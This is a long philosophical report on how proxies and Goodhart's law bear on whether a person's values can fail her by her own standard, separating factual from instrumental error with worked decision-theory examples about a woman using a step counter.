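# Factual and instrumental error as a test of when values fail their holder

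## How could values fail a person if they define her interests?

A person's interests are the things that make her life go better for her. Many economists and philosophers tie those interests to her own values, so that what is good for her is what she wants, or what she would want if she had her facts straight. This view is attractive partly because it gives strangers little room to overrule her about her own life. Yet people sometimes organise their lives around something, get it, and end up worse off, and it is natural to say that their values have failed them. If a person's values determine what is better or worse for her, it is hard to see what that failure could be.

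### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The puzzle is most acute for proxies, which are measures or targets that someone pursues in place of an aim that is harder to measure or pursue. For example, a ministry of education wants children to learn but cannot observe learning directly across thousands of classrooms, so it sets a standardised test and rewards the schools that do well. Before money depended on the results, the test may have been a fair guide, since children who had learned more tended to score higher. Now teachers have a reason to drill the kinds of question that appear on the test and drop material that never does. Scores rise, but the ministry can infer less about learning from them than before.

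This pattern is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone makes it a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who gave a paper in 1975, "Problems of Monetary Management", on the new practice of steering an economy by targets for the money supply. In a later account, reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened the old statistical relationships anyway. But he noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. So he proposed, as a passing joke, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

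Later writers extended the remark well beyond central banking. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, applies the name to the way hard optimisation magnifies a small mistake in specifying a goal. The broadest treatment is *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which collects more than twenty such patterns from economics, machine learning, neuroscience and ecology and proposes calling them all proxy failure.

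John and colleagues define proxy failure in terms of a regulator, which is anything that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others. The goal is the state the regulator tries to bring about, the agents are the people or things it rewards or selects, and the proxy is the feature of the agents it uses to approximate the goal. Proxy failure occurs when the proxy diverges from the goal, even partly. John and colleagues expect pressure towards it when the agents gain something by raising the proxy and can do so without advancing the goal.

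Their opening example meets both conditions. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared plague paid residents a bounty for each rat's tail. Tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, perhaps because catchers had left them alive to breed, and some residents began farming rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

A proxy can diverge from its goal to different degrees. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models a proxy *M* and a goal *G* that differ by an error term, so that *G* = *M* + *ξ*, and tracks the expected value of *G* as someone selects for higher values of *M*. In the weak case, the expected value of *G* stays below some ceiling short of its maximum, while in the strong case it falls. Since a proxy that has become less informative may harm no one, "proxy failure" will refer only to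 cases where pursuing a proxy makes the aim behind it go worse than it otherwise would have.

Either reading requires a goal distinct from the proxy. If the officials in Hanoi had wanted only tails, their scheme would have succeeded. Goal and proxy are easy to tell apart when a government wants one thing and pays for another, but harder when both belong to one person. John and colleagues extend their account to that case by treating a person as delegating tasks to parts of her own mind. They describe addiction as a case in which a drug raises the brain's internal signal of value without supplying anything of value.

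### Terminal and instrumental aims

Within one person, the distinction between goal and proxy is usually between terminal and instrumental aims. A terminal aim is something she wants for its own sake, and an instrumental aim is something she wants because she believes it serves a terminal aim.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* sets out the difference with a small model from decision theory. A man's sister has pneumonia, and he can give her penicillin or not. The model has a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and a probability for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of utility times probability:

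EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) × P(*o* | *a*)

Suppose the brother assigns a utility of 1 to his sister's survival and 0 to her death. If he thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving with penicillin and a 30% chance without it, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so he chooses to give her penicillin. The utility function contains only his terminal aim, her survival. His wish to give her penicillin also depends on the probabilities. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, though his terminal aim would be the same.

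So instrumental aims depend on beliefs in a way that terminal aims do not, at least in this model. In real people, the two can be hard to tell apart. English uses the word "want" for both, and according to the essay, people often cannot say which of their wants derive from which. Someone who favours a gun ban to reduce crime may take a moment to notice that she wants less crime for a further reason, such as saving lives.

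### The circularity problem

In 1982, the economist John Harsanyi stated an especially blunt version of the idea that values fix interests. He wrote that in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences", and he called this the principle of preference autonomy. Álvaro de Vita quotes the passage in *Individual preferences and social justice* and finds it disturbing, though he grants that it remains immensely influential in welfare economics.

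Taken at its word, the principle seems to rule out the kind of failure described above. Call the person, group or system whose values are in question the holder. The argument is short:

1. A holder's values fix her interests.
2. So her values cannot diverge from her interests.
3. A value system is a bad proxy for its holder's interests only if it can diverge from them.
4. So no value system can be a bad proxy for its holder's interests.

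The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, whom John and colleagues cite, accepted something close to this conclusion when they argued in 1988 that an addict's drug-taking by definition reflects his preferences. If so, his habit cannot be a case of proxy failure, because there is no separate goal that it fails to serve. John and colleagues object that this settles the matter by assumption. Their own account requires only that we not automatically equate what a person chooses with what she prefers in the sense that matters for her good. That is a fair reply to Becker and Murphy, but it leaves open the harder question of where the goal comes from, since John and colleagues allow almost any notion of utility or well-being to serve as the goal.

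A critic can answer this question in two ways. The first is to deny that values define a person's interests and judge them by an external benchmark, meaning a standard of what is good for her that does not come from her own aims. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes roughly this approach in *Value Capture* (2024), arguing that people who adopt ready-made institutional metrics as their values tend to flourish less than people who adjust their values in the light of experience. For readers who distrust talk of flourishing, he offers a plainer test of whether a life is rich and engaged or bored and listless. By either test, a person's values can fail her even if she endorses them without reservation.

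The obvious objection to an external benchmark is that it may have no authority over someone who does not share it. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi raised a version of this objection against the philosopher Tim Scanlon, who held that people desire things like friendship because they understand that such things are good for them. Harsanyi thought instead that such things are good for people because people desire them. He argued that friendship would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who had no desire for company and could not enjoy it. Scanlon's defenders can answer that these creatures have a different nature, so the example shows little about a human being who happens not to want friends. A critic who relies on an external benchmark has to take a side in this dispute.

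The argument above treats a person's values as a single block, but they include both terminal and instrumental aims. Suppose that only her terminal aims define her interests. Then those aims cannot diverge from her interests, but her instrumental aims and her choices can, because they also depend on what she believes and how well she reasons. This gives an internal standard that holds her terminal aims fixed and counts as failures only the factual and instrumental errors that lead her to act against them. The pairing of these two errors goes back to David Hume. A factual error is a false belief about the world, including about what causes what. An instrumental error is a choice that serves her terminal aims badly given what she believes.

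Harsanyi's view leaves room for failures of this kind, despite the bluntness of his principle. He imagines a man called Ron who has pneumonia and needs medicine A. Ron wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment, but B would do little for him. Ron would prefer A if he knew the medical facts, so Harsanyi calls his actual preference mistaken and bases his true interests on the corrected one. Ron already wants to recover, so nobody has to tell him that health is good for him.

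This report examines the internal standard, which is appealing because the holder doesn't have to accept anything about the good that she doesn't already accept. But it may miss some of the cases that first made people suspect a failure.

### Three versions of Ana

One example, adapted from Nguyen, recurs throughout. He describes a couple on holiday who turned down the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners with a friend when they had not met the day's target on their fitness trackers. He does not object to step counters as such. A person can use a step count as a rough guide to health, check after a few months whether she feels better, and change or drop the target if she does not. Problems start when she no longer checks whether the target is helping her.

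Suppose Ana wants to be healthy. She buys a step counter, sets a daily target, and a year later she meets it every day. She has also given up swimming, which the counter does not record, and she keeps walking despite the pain in her knees. Her health is worse than it would have been without the counter. An observer watching her for a week would see the same behaviour in each of the following versions.

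In version A, Ana believes that she only needs to walk enough steps to be healthy. She is wrong, but her behavior makes sense given that belief. A good doctor could probably change what she does in one conversation.

In version B, she knows that steps are not enough. If asked, she would say that her knees need rest and that she ought to swim as well, and she has time for both. But she plans her week around the step counter and leaves no room for anything else. The doctor could tell her nothing new. She needs a better plan, which she could have worked out from what she already believes.

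In version C, Ana began counting steps as a means to health and has come to want the steps for their own sake. Nguyen reports hearing from many people who put on a tracker for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that larger goal. He counts these as cases of value capture, his term for a simplified outside measure coming to dominate someone's practical reasoning. In the 1990s, Harsanyi noticed a similar change and listed keeping fit, making money and seeking status among the means that people turn into ends.

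In terms of the penicillin model, the fault in version A is in Ana's probabilities, since she misjudges what her walking will do for her. In version B her probabilities are sound, but the fault is in how she chooses based on them, because she passes over a plan that has a higher expected utility by her own figures. Both look like errors, and both fit the definition of proxy failure, because Ana still wants health and her pursuit of the count is damaging it.

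In version C, Ana's utility function has changed. If she still wants health as well as steps, one of her aims is going badly, though she may think the loss is worth it. If she has stopped caring about health altogether, the step count no longer stands in for anything, and by her present aims her year has been a success. Many people would still say that something had gone wrong with her. Nguyen can say so too, because he can appeal to flourishing. Someone who judges Ana only by her present aims seems to have no error to point to.

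## How can values fail by their holder's own standard?

The view that reason can find fault with beliefs and means, but never with ends, is usually called Humean. In *Of the will and direct passions*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume starts from the claim that passions, his word for both desires and emotions, do not represent anything. An angry person is simply in a certain state, much as she is when she is thirsty or more than five feet tall. Only things that represent the world can be true or false, so a passion can conflict with reason only through some judgment that accompanies it.

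Hume finds just two ways that values can fail by their holder's own standard. A person may feel a passion because she supposes that something exists when it does not, as when a householder fears a burglar but the noise downstairs is the cat. Or she may act on a passion by choosing means that will not achieve her end, because she is wrong about causes and effects. If she makes neither mistake, Hume sees no ground for criticism. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, or to prefer what he admits is his own lesser good to his greater.

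Hume can criticise Ana in version A, who chose poor means to health because she was wrong about what walking would do. He has more trouble with version B, where a week built around a step counter is also a poor means to health. The people he describes also deceive themselves about causes and effects, and Ana in version B does not. Later in the same discussion, Hume observes that people often knowingly act against their interest, but he explains this by violent passions that overpower calm ones and does not call it a failure of reason. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay concludes that if the only real practical reason is theoretical reasoning in the service of desire, then someone who knows the means to her end and fails to take them has done nothing contrary to reason.

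Most philosophers now count this as a mistake too. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, discusses the usual modern principle, which requires a person to take the means necessary to her ends. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, says that someone whose actions would not achieve her ends even if her beliefs were true makes "a special kind of practical error". This is an instrumental error, like Ana's in version B. The internal standard therefore keeps Hume's refusal to criticise terminal aims and his criticism of false judgments, but also criticises the failure to act well on true ones. This is close to instrumentalism, which Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, defines as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot.

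### Petrol in the gin bottle

In version A, it is not obvious whether Ana had good reason to walk as much as she did. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1979) raised the same question in *Internal and external reasons* about a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams thinks it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he has. But if he does drink it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief, and we can explain his action as we would any sensible one, by citing what he wanted and believed.

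Williams considers saying that the man does have a reason to drink, since the explanation of his action takes the same form whether his belief is true or false. He rejects this because he wants an account of reasons to cover what a person could conclude by deliberating well, and the man could not conclude by good deliberation that he should drink petrol. So on Williams's view, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong that the action would satisfy it. People can therefore be mistaken about their own reasons. The man wrongly thinks he has a reason to drink, and he doesn't know that he has a reason to put the glass down.

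Hubin takes a person's own desires or values as given and distinguishes judging his action by what is true, by what he believes, and by what his evidence supports. Suppose a friend had refilled a gin bottle with petrol as a prank and masked the smell. The man's evidence then supported his belief that he was drinking gin, and nobody could fault his thinking. If the glass reeked of petrol and he ignored it, his belief was false and he also handled his evidence badly, though the drink is equally bad for him in both cases.

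Hubin illustrates the difference with Amelia, who most wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She keeps the peace because she believes that harmony will eventually lead her mother to stop interfering, but only standing up to her mother would have that effect. If Amelia has no reason to suspect this, and some reason to believe the opposite, her persistence does not make her any less rational. Standing up to her mother would still serve her ends better, and Hubin thinks this is worth knowing from Amelia's own point of view. When she asks a friend for advice, she wants to hear what will improve the relationship, not what it would be reasonable to believe on the evidence she already has.

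The internal standard follows Hubin in counting a belief as a factual error if it is false. A false belief can make a person's aims go badly whether or not she had an excuse for holding it, so we can say that her values have failed her without blaming her.

### Measuring the loss

The penicillin model used one set of probabilities. To measure a failure, it needs two. Let *V* be the holder's terminal utility function, which stays fixed throughout. Let *p* be her own probabilities for what each action will lead to, and let *q* be the accurate ones. There are then three actions to compare:

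- *best* is the action with the highest expected *V* under *q*.
- *planned* is the action with the highest expected *V* under *p*.
- *done* is the action she actually takes.

To see what each action is really worth to her, take the expectation under *q*:

V(*a*) = Σ V(*o*) × *q*(*o* | *a*)

Her total loss is V(*best*) − V(*done*). Subtracting V(*planned*) and adding it back splits the loss into two parts:

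total loss = [V(*best*) − V(*planned*)] + [V(*planned*) − V(*done*)]

The first bracket is the factual part, which is what she would lose by perfectly carrying out a plan based on false beliefs. The second is the instrumental part, which is what she loses by departing from that plan.

"Accurate" here means matching the true chances, not correct in hindsight. If the brother gives his sister penicillin and she is among the 10% who die anyway, he has lost nothing in the relevant sense, because penicillin was the best choice given the true chances. He was unlucky, but neither his values nor his beliefs failed him.

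Suppose that walking only is worth 4 to Ana, mixed training (some walking and some swimming) is worth 9, and doing nothing is worth 0. These invented figures are expected values under *q*, measured by her own terminal aims. In version A, she believes that walking is worth 10, mixed training 8, and doing nothing 0, so she plans to walk even though mixed training is best. The table shows her loss if she walks as planned, if she does nothing, and if she ends up in mixed training by accident, perhaps because she signed the wrong form at the gym. The last row shows version B, where her probabilities are accurate but she walks anyway.

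| Ana's beliefs | What she plans | What she does | Factual part | Instrumental part | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Walking | Walking | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| False | Walking | Nothing | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| False | Walking | Mixed training, by a slip | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Accurate | Mixed training | Walking | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The first and last rows show the same behaviour and the same total loss, but the loss comes entirely from factual error in version A and entirely from instrumental error in version B.

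In the third row, Ana planned badly but failed to follow her plan, so the two mistakes cancelled and she ended up with the best option. The instrumental part is negative because it measures how much value she actually lost through the slip, and the slip helped. She still made an instrumental error, because by her own figures she gave up an option worth 10 for one worth 8. The difference between the expected *V* of *planned* and *done* under *p*, here 2, measures how badly she chose, apart from how things turned out. It can never be negative, because *planned* has the highest expected *V* under *p* by definition.

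Better discipline can hurt someone whose beliefs are wrong, because it may remove an instrumental error that was cancelling out a factual one. Suppose a coach notices that Ana is not following her plan and holds her to it. This corrects her instrumental error, but she drops from 9 to 4.

Learning the truth would not necessarily gain Ana the factual part of her loss, which is 5 in the second row. If a doctor corrected her beliefs and she stayed on the sofa anyway, she would still lose 9, all of it now instrumental. She gains the 5 only if she acts as well on her new beliefs as the formula assumes she could have acted on her old ones.

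A false belief causes a loss only if it changes what a person does. If Ana thought that walking was worth 6 and mixed training 8, she would be wrong about both, but she would still choose mixed training and lose nothing. The numbers have no fixed scale. If they were all doubled, they would describe the same preferences, so nobody can compare a loss of 5 for Ana with a loss of 5 for her neighbour.

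The distinction between truth and evidence fits into the same scheme. Call an action *supported* if it has the highest expected *V* given the probabilities that the holder's evidence supports. The factual part then divides again:

factual part = [V(*best*) − V(*supported*)] + [V(*supported*) − V(*planned*)]

If Ana relied on a reputable health leaflet that recommended walking above everything else, her evidence supported walking, and the whole loss of 5 comes from misleading evidence. If she threw away a physiotherapist's letter that explained why she should swim, her evidence supported mixed training, and the whole loss comes from how she treated that evidence. Her health suffers equally in both cases, but only in the second could she have avoided the loss by thinking harder about the evidence she already had.

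### Why the holder would accept correction

So far, someone else has supplied the probabilities *q*, and Ana might reasonably ask why she should care how her life scores by them. A theorem about free information gives one answer. It shows that a person with fixed aims has reason, by her own probabilities, to welcome free evidence, even when those probabilities are wrong.

Suppose the figures for Ana's options all come from one mistake about her knees. Walking is worth 16 if her knees are sound and −8 if they are fragile. Mixed training is worth 7 if they are sound and 11 if they are fragile, because swimming does more for people with fragile knees. Ana thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that her knees are fragile, but the accurate figure is 1 in 2. Using her probabilities, walking is worth ¾ × 16 + ¼ × (−8) = 10 and mixed training is worth ¾ × 7 + ¼ × 11 = 8. Using the accurate ones, they are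 worth 4 and 9, as before.

Now a clinic offers her a free scan that will show whether her knees are sound or fragile. If they are sound, she will walk and get 16. If they are fragile, she will switch to mixed training and get 11. She thinks the probability that they are sound is ¾, so her expected value with the scan is ¾ × 16 + ¼ × 11 = 14.75, compared with 10 without it. Ana therefore wants the scan even though she doesn't know that her probabilities are wrong. By the accurate probabilities, the scan raises her expected value from 4 to 13.5.

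The British statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a short note of 1967. Let *s* range over the possible states of the world, let *e* range over the possible results of an observation, and let *P* be the holder's probabilities. If she decides now, the best she can expect is

max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s*) V(*a*, *s*)

If she looks first, she can choose a different action after each result, so she expects

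Σ *P*(*e*) × [max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s* | *e*) V(*a*, *s*)]

where the outer sum runs over the results and the inner sum over the states. To see why the second quantity is never lower, take the action that looks best to her now and call it *a*\*. She could look at the evidence and then do *a*\* whatever it showed. That policy has exactly the expected value that *a*\* has now, because her probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, average out to her present probabilities. But she doesn't have to stick to *a*\*. After any result that makes another action look better, she can switch. So looking first is at least as good as deciding now, and strictly better if some result she considers possible would make her prefer a different action.

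Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why anyone should gather more evidence, but he was not the first to find the answer. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Ramsey (1990) proved much the same thing in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note first published sixty years after his death. Good's version covers evidence that a person learns for certain. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extends it to evidence that only shifts the person's probabilities, as a blurry scan might.

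The theorem depends on several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a 2021 blog post, calls the conclusion plainly false as a claim about all informed decisions. Getting the information must not take money, time or worry. It also must not change what the options are worth, and this assumption fails if bad news from the scan would frighten Ana out of exercising altogether. She has to revise her probabilities by the standard Bayesian rule and then choose the action that looks best, so the theorem does not apply to a person who expects to panic or procrastinate after hearing the result. *V* has to stay fixed, which leaves open how to treat information that changes her aims. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, also considers theories of rational choice other than the standard one.

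Two further limits matter more for the internal standard. First, the theorem concerns what Ana expects, and she can be wrong about the source as well as about her knees. If she trusts a quack, she will expect to gain from his advice but may end up worse off. The argument therefore supports giving her good evidence, but not everything that someone might offer her as a correction. Second, if Ana were certain that her knees were sound, the theorem would still hold, but only because the two quantities would be equal. She would see no point in the scan, though she would not object to it.

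Still, most people are not certain of everything that bears on their plans. When they learn that a belief was false, they can usually recognise that they would have wanted to know, which is different from learning that someone else has a low opinion of their priorities. The case for correcting an instrumental error is simpler and needs no theorem. If Ana is on the sofa and believes a walk is worth 10 to her, she would do better by her own present figures to get up.

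### Is truth an outside standard?

A critic may object that the standard is external, because Ana believes *p* but is assessed with a loss formula that uses *q*. Anyone who rejects external benchmarks because they let strangers overrule Ana about her life should also be suspicious of this formula, since it lets strangers overrule her about her knees.

Truth is an outside standard, since believing that her knees are sound does not make Ana's knees sound, but it is a standard of fact. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's theory of means-end reasoning, classes the question of which means will achieve an end as a theoretical question about what is the case. Replacing *p* with *q* changes the answer but leaves *V* unchanged. Facts therefore allow Ana's values to diverge from her interests without a second set of values to judge her by, as the circularity argument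 required.

Moreover, Ana's aims already refer to the facts. She wants to be healthy, and a sincere but false belief that she was healthy would not satisfy her. The man in Williams's example wants gin, so the taste of petrol will disappoint him even if no one tells him he made a mistake.

Williams also describes a case in which an outsider does bring in a foreign value. In Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave", Owen's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and sound deliberation from what he cares about would not lead him to enlist. His family do not think he has misunderstood what soldiers do, and they would still say he has a reason to join even if they knew that none of his own motives supported it. They are telling him to want something else, whereas a friend who tells the drinker that his glass contains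 petrol is giving him information he can use to get what he already wants.

Real advice often mixes facts with value judgments. When a doctor says that mixed training is worth 9 to Ana and walking is worth 4, she is reporting what each will do to Ana's body, but she may also be assuming how much each effect matters. The doctor might give great weight to a long life, while Ana cares more about walking in the hills with her sister this summer. If the doctor fills in *V* with her own idea of health, she brings an external benchmark into a calculation that looks purely medical. The reply to the objection works only if the experts supply *q* and Ana supplies *V*. That separation is hard to maintain with a word like "health", which is partly a description and partly a judgment about what matters.

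### Do only beliefs fail?

Hume suggests a different objection. He says that a passion is unreasonable only when it accompanies a false judgment, and adds that even then "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". If so, Ana's values were fine in version A and her belief about walking failed her, which means the internal standard tests beliefs rather than values.

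The objection is right about terminal aims. The standard measures failure against *V*, so *V* itself can never count as having failed anyone. The loss formula therefore cannot show that a person's deepest aims can be bad for her, however large the loss.

But people's values, in the ordinary sense, include much more than their terminal aims. Ana would say that hitting her step count matters to her. She plans her days around it, and she feels pleased when she reaches it and guilty when she doesn't. In version A, this aim is instrumental, and nothing would support it without her belief that steps will make her healthy. Hume describes the same dependence a few lines later. He may long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, but his longing ceases once someone convinces him that it doesn't. And when he wills an action only as a means to something else, he becomes indifferent to it as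 soon as he discovers that it won't work.

Williams allows us to describe the drinker both as wanting to drink gin and as wanting to drink what is in this bottle. The first desire is fine, but the second exists only because of a false belief, and acting on it would mean drinking petrol. The trouble began with the belief, but blaming only the belief leaves out the desire through which it does harm. Similarly, Ana's attachment to her step count was part of what guided her, and it led her away from what she wanted.

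How many of a person's values the standard can criticise therefore depends on how many are instrumental, that is, adopted as means because of some belief. If people want most of what they call their values for their own sake, there is much less to criticise.

Version B causes a separate problem for the claim that only beliefs fail. Ana's beliefs there are accurate, but she loses 5 because she plans badly from them. Williams says that practical deliberation includes working out how to combine several aims, for example by ordering them in time, and Ana neglects this step. Hume's remark that our passions yield "without any opposition" once we see our mistake also does not fit her very well, because she saw the mistake and kept planning around the counter.

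### Korsgaard's challenge and Hubin's reply

The most serious challenge to the instrumental half of the standard comes from the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that philosophers in Hume's tradition cannot explain how the principle of taking the means to one's ends could guide anyone. She reads Hume as identifying a person's end with whatever they want most, and as judging what they want most by what they actually do. On that reading, nobody can fail to take the means to their ends. If Ana stays on the sofa, then staying there was what she wanted most. The principle therefore gives no guidance, because anything a person does counts as following it.

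The problem with choosing *V* after the fact, so that whatever Ana does has the highest expected *V* given her beliefs, is that *planned* and *done* are then always the same action. This makes the instrumental part of the loss zero by definition, for her and for everyone else.

Some economists have deliberately adopted this view of preference, calling it revealed preference. Hubin quotes Amartya Sen's complaint that with such definitions "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility", and compares the resulting theory to the king in *The Little Prince*, whom no one disobeys because he only commands people to do what they were going to do anyway.

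Hubin agrees with Korsgaard that a theory like this is empty, but he attributes the emptiness to revealed preference. The idea of means and ends does not require identifying a person's ends with her conduct. In an earlier version of his example, Amelia regularly says things to her mother that start a quarrel. She says them voluntarily and on purpose, but she does not want to quarrel. Her ends and her conduct differ, so advice based on her ends can differ from what she is already doing.

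Her ends can also differ from what she deliberately pursues, as when she pursues harmony because she falsely believes it will cure the relationship. Hubin suggests that a person's ends are the states of affairs she values in themselves, while her pursuits include everything she sets out to bring about. He also doubts that Korsgaard has read Hume correctly. Hume writes that we sometimes choose means insufficient for our ends, and it is hard to see how Hume could have believed both that and the view she attributes to him.

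This seems enough to answer the first part of Korsgaard's argument, as long as there is some evidence about people's aims besides the behaviour being assessed. How good that evidence can be is a separate problem.

The second part of her argument is harder to dismiss. Korsgaard says that if we distinguish what Ana really wants from what she does, we can criticise her only by claiming that she ought to pursue what she really wants, even when she feels tempted to do something else. The instrumental principle cannot supply that "ought", because it gives us a reason to take the means only if we already have a reason to pursue the end. Korsgaard concludes that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some ends are themselves required. If she is right, a critic who accuses Ana of an instrumental error relies on a standard for ends after all, and the internal standard loses its main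 attraction.

Hubin answers with an analogy from the philosophy of law. A statute is legally valid because the legislature passed it in the proper way, and the rules for passing statutes may be valid because of some more basic rule. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought that the most basic rule must be valid too, but he could find nothing that made it valid, so he said that lawyers presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart thought this was confused. He held that the ultimate rule sets the test for validity within a legal system and is itself neither valid nor invalid. The people in that society accept it. Hart compared Kelsen's view to saying that we assume, but can never demonstrate, that the standard metre bar in Paris is correct.

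Hubin thinks that a person's ultimate ends play the same role for her reasons that Hart's ultimate rule plays for laws. Her ends are facts about her psychology, neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and an action's being rationally advisable for her consists in its standing in the right relation to those facts. Ana's ends need no authority of their own to give her reason to take the means to them, just as Hart's ultimate rule need not be valid for other laws to be valid under it. Hubin calls this the "groundless normativity" of instrumental reason.

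Hubin acknowledges that saying Ana has a reason to swim, in this sense, means only that swimming best promotes her ends. It doesn't settle what she should do, all things considered. He says he would urge people whose fundamental values are those of the Nazi party to act against the reasons those values give them. Korsgaard was asking for something with more authority, and a Kantian could fairly say that Hubin has given up on her question instead of answering it. Hubin admits that anyone is free to find his question uninteresting.

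Hubin's modest sense is enough to decide whether values can fail their holder, though, and even that may be more than the argument needs. The loss formula contains no "ought". If Ana's terminal aims define her interests, an action with lower expected *V* leaves her with worse prospects, whether or not it breaks a rule of reason, and even if there is no such rule. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay argues that a genuine instrumental norm must be one that we could reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also violate, and that no interpretation of the norm meets both conditions. If he is right, Ana has violated no instrumental norm by staying on the sofa, but she has still lost the 4 points that her own plan would have given her and the further 5 that she would have gained from a better one.

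## Which Goodhart failures rest on a false belief or a bad choice of means?

Ana's belief that walking is enough for health is one of several mistakes that can make pursuing a proxy backfire. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways this can happen by mechanism. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal *G* but can only observe a proxy *M*, and who keeps only the options that score above some threshold on *M*. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between *M* and *G* that results from this optimisation. They describe four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

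The internal standard requires an error that harms the holder, whereas their definition doesn't require the regulator to be wrong about anything or the goal to be harmed. To apply the internal standard to a variant, we have to ask what false belief would make the effect hurt the regulator, and what would happen if she knew better. She could also know better and plan as though she didn't, as Ana does in version B, and then the same loss would come from an instrumental error.

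### Regressional: part of a high score is luck

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random noise:

*M* = *G* + noise

Suppose a clinic has tried hundreds of exercise programmes, each on a handful of patients, and scored them by how much those patients improved. Each score is the sum of *G*, how good the programme really is, and noise, the luck of which patients tried it. *G* and the noise are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Ana finds a programme with a score of 4.

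She should expect it to be worth 2. The score is the sum of two quantities with the same distribution, so she has no reason to credit more of it to one than to the other. In general, for independent normal distributions centred on zero, the expected goal given a score of *m* is

E(*G* | *M* = *m*) = *m* × Var(*G*) / [Var(*G*) + Var(noise)]

and when both variances are 1, the fraction is ½.

If Ana expects 4, she is making a mistake known as the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that even if every estimate is right on average, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will tend to be disappointed. In one of their examples, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who takes it at face value will be disappointed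 by that much on average. The average disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 apart, according to the revised figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

Their remedy, quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to start with a probability distribution for the true values, update it on the estimates using Bayes's rule, and rank the options by the resulting averages. This lowers Ana's 4 to a 2 before she chooses. *Embedded Agency* accordingly treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to beat. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided, but they mean the gap between the score and the goal, which Ana can expect even though she can't close it.

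She can still go wrong by starting from the wrong distribution. If she overestimates how much programmes differ and gives *G* a variance of 3, she will expect 4 × ¾ = 3. She will then be disappointed by 1 on average, even though she applied Bayes's rule correctly.

If the noise has the same variance for every programme, her false expectation does her no harm, because the programme with the highest score also has the highest expected *G*, and she picks it either way. The false expectation can harm her when she compares the programme with an option whose value is known more precisely. Suppose she knows that her present routine is worth 3. If she expects 4 from the new programme, she switches and loses 1 on average. Or suppose the clinic tested another programme on many more patients, which reduced the variance of its noise to ¼, and that programme scored 3. Its expected value is 3 × 1/(1 +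 ¼) = 2.4, so it is the better choice, but Ana will reject it if she compares raw scores.

If Ana is informed and has nothing better available, she takes the programme that scored 4, expects 2, and on average gets 2. That is less than the score suggests, but she has made no error. Her choice isn't a proxy failure either, because her health does better than if she had picked a programme at random.

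Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this kind of case benign. They prove that if the goal and the noise are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the noise, the expected goal rises without limit as the threshold rises, while the correlation between score and goal among the remaining options shrinks to zero. Requiring a high score is therefore still worthwhile, although the score becomes nearly useless for ranking the options that pass.

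These results depend on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. If the errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, large ones are much more common, and a very high score may be more likely to come from a large error, such as someone at the clinic typing 40 instead of 4, than from an outstanding programme. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the tail of the error distribution determines whether pushing a measure too far is merely useless for the goal or harms it.

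Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a harmful case in which large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. As the threshold *m* rises, the expected goal falls towards its minimum of zero in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where a higher *b* means a thinner tail. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when *b* = 3 and to a sixteenth when *b* = 5, so thinner tails make the outcome worse in this example.

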